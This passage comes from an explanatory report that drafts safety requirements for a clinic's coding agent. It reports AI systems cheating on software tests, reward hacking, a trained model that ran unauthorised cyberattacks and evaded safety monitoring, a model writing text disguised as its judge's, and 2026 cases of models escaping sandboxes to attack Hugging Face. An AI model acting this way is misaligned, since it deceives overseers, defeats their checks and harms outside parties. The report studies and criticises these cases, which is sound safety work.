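METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving runs out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

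Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts cheating as failure. That rule is right for the clinic, which gets nothing from a faked repair. It is less suitable for assessing how dangerous a model could be, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. An evidence clause should specify the rule before testing starts, or a developer could pick whichever of the three numbers looks best. It should also specify who controls publication, since OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

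### Whether the habit spreads

Reward hacking can cause worse problems than a faked repair. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, reports experimental evidence that a model that learns to hack its reward in training can also start to misbehave in other ways.

A later Anthropic experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tested the effect on a larger scale. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well in tests that had no obvious scorer. This suggests that the model pursues reward wherever it detects a way to earn it, so a safety test without a visible score could miss the problem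 completely.

The experiment used a deliberately high concentration of hackable environments, so it doesn't show how much damage a few accidental ones would do. Still, a developer can't assume that hackable training tasks are harmless. In an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave it no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added to its tests a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution, and has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models improve.

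Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed. A model that hacks with permission should then be less likely to learn to hack without it. Tan and colleagues found that this could prevent wider misbehaviour, and Azarbal and colleagues found that it could reduce reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic cautions, in its own work on the method, that a good prompt is hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the more serious worry that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Developers who use such remedies should therefore test the agent in settings that resemble its training as well as in ordinary ones.

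### A draft requirement for the clinic agent

The draft leaves the reward function alone and limits what the finished agent does when a test and a ticket disagree:

If a ticket's tests contradict the ticket, the agent must report the conflict to staff and must not make the tests pass. This requirement covers the kinds of software tickets the clinic received in the past year, with the agent able to read the tests but not change them. An independent tester must prepare 300 tickets that the developer has not seen. In 150 of them, chosen at random, the tester must alter a test so that no correct repair can pass, and a second programmer must confirm this. The agent cheats if it passes the altered test or tries to change the tests or the program that scores them. To show with 95% confidence that the agent cheats on at most 1 in 50 such tickets, the tester must find no cheating in the 150. The agent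 must complete at least 120 of the other 150 tickets honestly. The tester must judge these with hidden tests, and a programmer must read the code wherever the hidden and visible results differ. The tester must set the scoring rules beforehand, report every run and count any cheating as failure. The tester must use new tickets for each new version of the agent.

If 1% of tickets contain such a conflict, the threshold allows one faked repair about every 125 days. The 150 ordinary tickets are there to catch an agent that reports a conflict every time.

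The test's main weakness is that it becomes a new proxy as soon as the clinic publishes it. The developer could train the agent to compare every test with its ticket and report any mismatch. That agent would pass but might still close tickets by marking them as duplicates, or silence an error message instead of repairing the fault. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to this score as much as to any other. Keeping the 300 tickets secret helps only a little, because the developer can write thousands like them from the text of the requirement. Even a developer who never trains on such tickets might build ten versions of the agent and release the one that does best on them. The tester could add other kinds of trap without announcing them, but the developer would then have to meet a standard it isn't allowed to read.

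## Scalable oversight: supervising work that is costly to judge

A programmer can usually tell whether a repair is fake by reading it carefully, but this takes time. Suppose a thorough review takes an hour, the clinic agent changes the code ten times a day, and the clinic can pay for two and a half hours of review a day. Most changes then go live after only quick checks, such as running the tests.

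Amodei and colleagues described the same shortage in training. The designer of a cleaning robot may care how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training run. Training therefore relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. These signals miss a broken vase or a mess under the rug, which a thorough review would penalise, so scarce oversight makes side effects and reward hacking worse.

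"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests giving an agent its true score on only a small share of runs, from which it could learn when more easily measured signals are reliable. The agent might also choose which runs to have reviewed, picking those it would learn the most from. As a first experiment, the paper proposes showing the score on a random 10% of runs and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw every score.

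### When the reviewer knows less than the system

More reviewing time would solve that problem. Researchers have since concentrated on a harder one, in which the overseer is less able than the system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if none of them could find a fault in that code.

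In both forms, scalable oversight is a property of a supervision process, which includes the system, the reviewers, their tools and their time. The same agent could be well supervised at a hospital with ten programmers and badly supervised at a clinic with none. The developer alone can't guarantee good oversight, so a requirement has to apply to the clinic too. It can specify which reviewers must judge the agent's work, with what tools, in how much time and how accurately.

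The requirement has to include the amount of human review because a system's accuracy doesn't determine it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A clinic with 40 tickets a day would have to review about 16 of them with the first system and about 12 with the second.

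### Breaking a task into parts

One way to help reviewers is to give them smaller questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that somebody can solve in a manageable time. To judge a change to the reminder software, the clinic might ask which patients get a message, when it goes out, and what happens if a phone number is missing. A reviewer could answer each question from a few lines of code.

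Iterated amplification turns this into a training method. A person splits a hard question into parts, has a model answer each part, and combines the answers. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person then uses the improved model on the parts of a harder question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) classes iterated amplification among methods that use oversight to produce a training signal.

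Small chances of error add up, though. If a reviewer judges each of 20 parts correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 20 judgements are right only 82% of the time. Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. One function might store appointment times in universal time while another reads them as local time, and a reviewer who sees only one function at a time would approve both.

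### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems should compete to show a person the part that matters. A debate has four steps:

1. Both systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

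After training, people can use the answers without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the clinic's work. One system (the writer) writes a large code change, and another (the critic) looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step that calls a library (code that somebody else wrote). The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library, so the judge now has to check only the version number.

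A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument and ignores the rest. Suppose the clinic agent reports that 37 of 1,024 patient records lack a phone number. The agent must also give a count for each half of the records, and the two counts must add up to 37. If 37 is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, so a rival picks that half and asks for the counts of its two halves. After ten halvings one record is left, and the judge looks at it. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.

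They also worked out how far this could go in principle. Replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system offers evidence and H checks it, they can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. In a debate, the first system wins question q if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

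The first debater can force a win if it has an opening statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, it has a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge H decides in its favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE probably includes many problems far harder than those in NP.

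Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should also treat learning as central, because real debaters have to learn how to play. In the 2018 proposal's only experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a judge program. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

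### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Refuting a lie can be harder than telling one. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two large primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and so will probably challenge a true one and lose.

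Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose naturally in earlier debate experiments. It could easily arise with software if an agent defended a change with 500 claims, each about a different function. A critic might have good reason to expect a fault but be unable to find it.

Prover-estimator debate is a proposed remedy in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error.

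Suppose there are ten subclaims, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. The prover picks one, and it is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided each claim splits into few subclaims.

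The method also rejects some correct arguments. It needs arguments to be ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of studies favour a drug, the claim that most studies favour it has ρ = 4. A conclusion that depends on 20 steps all being right has ρ = 20, so a 1% chance of error in each step can become a 20% chance of error in the conclusion. The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With three levels of splitting, it is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/160,000 for ρ = 20.

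For safety, it is better to reject a sound argument than to accept a flawed one. But a lot of ordinary software is like the 20-step argument in that one wrong line can break it, so I expect the restriction to matter for code. The theory is also still changing. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three members of the team later found and corrected the error.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

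A developer can also leave the reviewer's mistakes in the training data and hope that the model learns to do better than its labels. Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, which made it the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
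3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.

A large model has already learned a lot from its original training text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task people want done. This may be why the student did not simply copy the mistakes in the labels.

To score the result, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

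If the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, then PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%. On language tasks, a GPT-4-family model trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was particularly poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to judging an agent's work.

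Calculating the share of the gap recovered requires knowing the highest accuracy the large model could have reached. In the example, the student recovered 37.5% of the gap if the large model could have reached 100%, but 75% if it could have reached only 80%. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have correct answers for tasks that people can't evaluate, and those are the tasks that most need oversight. Without correct answers, nobody can measure the accuracy of the student or the supervisor either.

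Researchers can partly get around this by choosing tasks that experts can judge but ordinary reviewers can't, then testing whether the reviewers do as well as the experts when a model helps them. This design, called sandwiching, uses expert performance as the upper benchmark, so it works only for tasks that some person can judge.

### What happens as the gap grows

Oversight gets harder as systems become stronger. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily in an image-recognition test as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

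Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect in four games between an overseer and a stronger system. They rated ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to earn about 91% of the match points. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. Across a total gap of 400 Elo points, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for a war game. The games differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show that debate is five times better than code review. Success fell further for stronger systems, which suggests that a clinic whose reviewers pass a test with this year's agent should test them again with next year's.

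### Experiments with debate and critique

Early results of debate depended on what the judge could see. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found weak effects or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The clinic is more like the second case, because its reviewers can see all of the code.

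In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Accuracy rose most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when several judges' choices were combined in a weighted vote.

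These are real gains, but guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a reviewer who is right 57.6% of the time provides little protection. Debate helped some AI judges, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but may have hurt others. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

Elasky and colleagues studied a simpler arrangement for programming problems and logic puzzles, in which one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, and a weaker model judges. Compared with having the proposer argue alone, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

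The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations without a gain, judges checked much less themselves once a critic was present, which resembles automation bias in people. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the clinic can test both conditions before it buys an AI assistant for its reviewers.

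*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models work out their disagreement together and let the judge verify the result. This removes the reward for winning an argument, though two similar models may agree on a mistake.

### Why training can spoil the reviewers' verdicts

A reviewer's approval becomes less informative when a developer trains the agent to obtain it. Suppose 80% of the agent's repairs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved repair is good is then

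0.76 / (0.76 + 0.04) = 95%.

Training rewards every approved repair, including bad ones that look good, so the agent's bad repairs become harder to spot. If reviewers end up approving 80% of the bad repairs, the chance that an approved repair is good falls to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.16), or 83%, only slightly above the 80% the clinic could have assumed without any reviewers.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. When the judge worked alone, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text made to look as if the judge or a critic had written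 it. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In a second version, they also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers.

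Kenton and colleagues report this as 45% of the gap recovered, measured from the model trained without a critic. Burns and colleagues would measure from the weak supervisor, which here is the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, and measured from that baseline, debate recovered 76% of the gap and training without a critic recovered 56%. A requirement that states a PGR therefore has to specify both the starting point and the ceiling.

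The critic also needed limits. Without a word limit, it learned to write long critiques that the judge believed, and it won almost every time. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will by default produce models that exploit the judge. They also expect persuasion to be harder to resist in subjects without clear right answers.

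*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that long training on weak labels leads a strong model to fit the errors in those labels, so a developer can limit the damage by stopping training early. The clinic can also keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training and compare those reviewers' approval rate with that of the others.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

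The clinic can plant faults to test its code reviewers, as it does in the drills for stopping the agent. This avoids much of the missing-ceiling problem because the tester knows where each planted fault is without judging all of the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends known-wrong cases for training overseers as well, but the clinic should use different cases for the test.

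The tester also has to include sound work and count false alarms. Otherwise, a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. This matters more when reviewers use AI critics. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

### A draft requirement for the clinic agent

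The draft tests the reviewers and their AI assistant together:

> The clinic's reviewers, using their usual AI assistant, shall catch at least 80% of serious faults in the agent's code changes, at 95% confidence, and spend an average of at most 15 minutes of staff time on each change. This applies to the kinds of changes the agent made in the past three months. An independent tester shall choose 180 of those changes that the reviewers have not seen and plant one fault in each of 60, picked at random. A language model at least as capable as the agent shall write the faults, with instructions to hide them, and the tester shall confirm each fault by making the software fail. The reviewers shall identify at least 54 of the 60 faults and wrongly reject at most 12 of the 120 unaltered changes. The assistant shall run on a different model from the agent. The clinic shall record the cost of staff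 time and computing, and repeat the test whenever the reviewers, the assistant or the agent change, including after any training on the reviewers' verdicts.

A team that catches only 80% of faults in the long run would find 54 or more in the test about 3% of the time, so the test meets the 95% standard. It takes at most 45 hours of staff time. In normal use, reviewing ten changes a day at 15 minutes each takes two and a half hours, which is as much time as the clinic can spare. If one change in 50 has a serious fault and reviewers miss a fifth of those, they will miss a serious fault about once every 25 working days.

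The weakest part is the assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as the agent's own. If the developer has trained the agent on reviewers' verdicts, its remaining faults are the kind that reviewers tend to approve, and another model's attempts to hide a fault may be easier to spot. The clinic can check this roughly by recording faults found after approval. If reviewers caught five real faults in three months and patients later ran into five more, the reviewers caught at most half, even if they found all 60 planted ones.

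## Safe exploration: limiting harm while a system learns

Reviewers can reject a faulty change before it goes live, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to carry out an action before the action can be scored. If the developer trained the clinic agent on the live calendar, the agent might delete some bookings before it learned not to.

Safe exploration means that the actions an agent tries in order to learn do not cause unacceptable harm. An agent can behave well by the end of training and still fail this requirement because of harm it caused during training. Whether a mistake causes harm depends on where the agent makes it. For example, deleting 500 invented bookings in a copy of the calendar harms nobody.

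### Safe in the end or safe all along

Training produces a series of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K, each a small revision of the one before. Let J_C(π) be the harm that one episode, or attempt at a task, is expected to cause under policy π. "Safe once trained" is a claim about the last policy only:

J_C(π_K) ≤ d.

"Safe throughout training" is a claim about all of them:

J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K.

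Suppose the clinic agent double-books 50 patients per episode at the start of training and none at the end. It meets the first condition with d = 0 but fails the second badly. In a paper, "safe reinforcement learning" can refer to either condition, so an inspector has to find out which policies the reported figures describe.

### A limit on average harm

The usual mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward R, it has a cost C(s, a), which might be 1 whenever an action causes an incident and 0 otherwise. The agent has to

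maximise E[R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]
subject to E[C(s₁, a₁) + … + C(s_T, a_T)] ≤ d.

The designer sets the limit d directly, which is easier to explain to a clinic than the weight λ in an impact penalty. But d limits only an average, so an agent can stay within it and still cause a disaster in one episode. Suppose two agents each run for 1,000 episodes. Agent A causes 100 incidents in one episode and none in the rest, while Agent B causes one incident in each of 100 episodes. Both average 0.1 incidents per episode, so the limit treats them the same.

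| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of episodes with any incident | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average over the worst 1% of episodes | 10 | 1 |

Both agents meet a limit of d = 0.1. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode, for example P(any incident) ≤ 0.01. Agent A passes and agent B fails, because this constraint doesn't account for how bad an episode is. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst share of episodes. A limit of 5 on the worst 1% rejects agent A and accepts agent B.

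The clinic's choice of constraint should depend on the kind of harm. A receptionist who could handle ten double bookings spread over a month may not be able to handle ten in one morning, so for double bookings I would limit the worst 1% of outcomes. Even one leaked patient list is too many, so a chance constraint fits better for leaks.

Both measures take more data to estimate than an average does. The worst 1% of 1,000 episodes is only ten episodes, and a tester who watched agent A for 500 episodes would have about a 61% chance of seeing no incident.

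### Learning the limit from incidents

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method designed to keep the policy within the limit at every revision. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates how small changes would affect reward and cost. Among the changes that keep the estimated cost within d, it makes the one with the largest expected gain in reward. If the policy is already over the limit, the algorithm makes a change purely to reduce cost.

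The method comes with a guarantee for each new policy:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits how far one revision may move the policy, γ is the discount applied to later costs, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action could change the expected future cost in any state. With the ordinary settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is d + 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the guarantee permits an excess of 14, which is useless for a limit of 0.1. Actual excesses are usually far smaller, but an inspector can't use the theorem to show that they will be.

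The algorithm doesn't need a model of the world, but it needs a cost function that covers every kind of incident and an initial policy that is already within the limit. It estimates costs from experience, so the incidents it learns from must be tolerable.

### Blocking an action in time

Shielding needs much more knowledge in advance, but it can prevent the first incident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) starts with a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm uses these to compute the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield is a program that allows only actions that keep the agent within those states.

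A shield has to look ahead because some actions make a violation unavoidable several steps later. Suppose an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres a second. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres. A guard that waited until the tank was full would act too late.

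The agent can learn freely within the shield's limits, and the guarantee holds from its first attempt. But the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the valve actually lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 94 litres floods the room. For the clinic, a shield could enforce a rule such as "back up the database before changing its structure", because the model needs only a few facts about backups. But nobody could write a model that predicts the effects of all the code the agent might try.

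### Expanding from what is known to be safe

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the agent starts in a small set of safe states and that similar states are about equally safe. Give each state a safety score, which must be at least h, and suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. If measurements show with high confidence that the score at x is at least l(x), then a state x′ is safe whenever

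l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

With l(x) = 10, L = 2 per metre and h = 0, everything within 5 metres of x is safe. The agent measures the score at the edge of this area and expands it again. The agent must also be able to get back, since a rover could reach a safe crater floor and be stuck there. The team tested the method on a simulated rover with surface maps of Mars.

The method requires knowing a safe place to start, how actions move the agent, and how quickly safety can change. The last assumption fails at a cliff and in most software, where one wrong character can turn a harmless command into a destructive one. The clinic can apply the idea more loosely by trying a new version on five volunteers' bookings, then fifty, then everyone's. This limits the damage but doesn't prove that the next step is safe, because a larger group may include the first patient without a phone number.

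### What Safety Gym measured

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit was 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

Constrained policy optimization did poorly, often exceeding the limit because of errors in its approximations. A simpler approach, the Lagrangian method, was more reliable. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ after each round:

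λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If λ starts low, the penalty becomes strong only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so a method that ends up safe may get there by being unsafe first.

Ray and colleagues therefore recommended also reporting unsafe steps over the whole of training. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so even an agent that stayed at the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout would take 250,000 of them. That many would be unacceptable in a warehouse, though they are harmless in a simulator.

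Safety Gym is now mainly of historical interest. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji et al., 2023) extends it with tasks that include camera images and several agents, and supplies 16 algorithms for comparison. Larger comparisons make it easier to choose an algorithm, but a table of results for finished policies omits the incidents that occurred during training.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

All of these methods assume something about the dangers, as any method must. Suppose one of n identical buttons wipes the clinic's database. Let pᵢ be the probability that the first button a learner presses is button i. Before that press, the learner has seen nothing that shows which button is dangerous, so pᵢ doesn't depend on which one it is. If button i is dangerous, the learner wipes the database with probability at least pᵢ. A learner that is safe whichever button is dangerous must therefore have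 pᵢ = 0 for all i, which means it never presses anything. If a learner is certain to press a button, its risk is at least 1/n for at least one choice of dangerous button.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) proved a more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment must keep exploring. Under an assumption about the environment, that agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

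Both arguments assume that some mistakes can't be undone. If the clinic can restore the database in ten minutes, pressing buttons is a reasonable way to learn. But knowing that the backup works is prior knowledge, and so is the information in a label that says "delete". For safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues suggested demonstrations, simulators and human supervision, each of which gives the agent information it would otherwise have to get from an accident.

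### Frontier models that reached outside systems

The largest language models now learn partly by running commands and using tools over long tasks. Nobody can write a cost function that lists every harmful command, so developers rely on a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The prior knowledge this approach depends on is a single claim, that the model's actions cannot affect anything outside the sandbox.

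That claim proved false several times in 2026. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models accessing real organisations' systems during evaluations. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access from a network that should have blocked it.

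Strictly speaking, only the September case was exploration, because a model doesn't learn from a test unless the developer trains on the results. But the harm to an outside organisation is the same in testing as in training, and a requirement that covered only training would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After the September breach, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the decision was unrelated to any security incidents, so a pause alone is poor evidence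 that something went wrong.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's new target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Most of the delay is therefore in deciding to give the order. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

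By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. The rest of its approach depends on the sandboxes holding, so this adversarial testing has to continue as the models improve.

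### What OpenAI would require before a run

A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation earlier, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to match the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power.

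The documentation would cover three layers of protection:

- In training, the developer finds and repairs tasks that reward cheating and checks whether the model recognises tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that recognition above a set level should block the run, and that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise its thoughts.
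- For containment, the developer secures both the sandbox and the research systems around it, attacks them repeatedly to find gaps, and keeps records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, a live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The approval process is the most unusual part. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not help write the document writes a dissent that looks for flaws in its argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the developer follows a plan for pausing the affected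 runs. After a serious incident, the developer investigates the cause, notifies affected outsiders quickly and publishes its findings.

An inspector can check much of this by reading the dissent, confirming that three people signed, and triggering an alert to see whether the run pauses. The monitoring system's standard, "high recall", would need a numerical threshold and a set of planted incidents to measure recall on.

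### What critics find missing

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the proposal far better than current practice but doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of precautions covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and a safety case also needs an argument that the remaining dangers are acceptable. He would also extend the veto to the board and technical staff, because the named reviewers are all at about the same level of management.

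His most useful objection is that developers should count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model stops before succeeding. If a sandbox stops 99 attempts in 100, about a hundred attempts will typically occur before a developer who counts only breaches records the first incident. Counting attempts would give a warning while the sandbox was still working.

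A harder disagreement is about what the limit should be. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI takes reinforcement learning as a given and then tries to keep incidents low. He thinks a developer should first guarantee that its training will not interfere with anyone else's systems (d = 0 for outsiders, in the terms used above), and that any difficulty in doing so is the developer's problem. Thezvi could accept some expected damage if it were bounded and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it might be catastrophic.

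I think Heelan is right about the threshold. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and it is easier to inspect a network for connections than to estimate the expected damage from a model that finds one. But a threshold of zero is still a design requirement, and no inspector can be certain that a complicated network meets it.

Outsiders may also struggle to check the documents. In November, OpenAI appointed four outside organisations as assessors, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. But the assessors lack access to the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standard for such assessments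 exists yet and that it expects to deepen them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### A draft requirement for the clinic agent

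The clinic's developer wants to keep training the agent on new kinds of tickets. The draft allows this only where mistakes cannot reach anybody:

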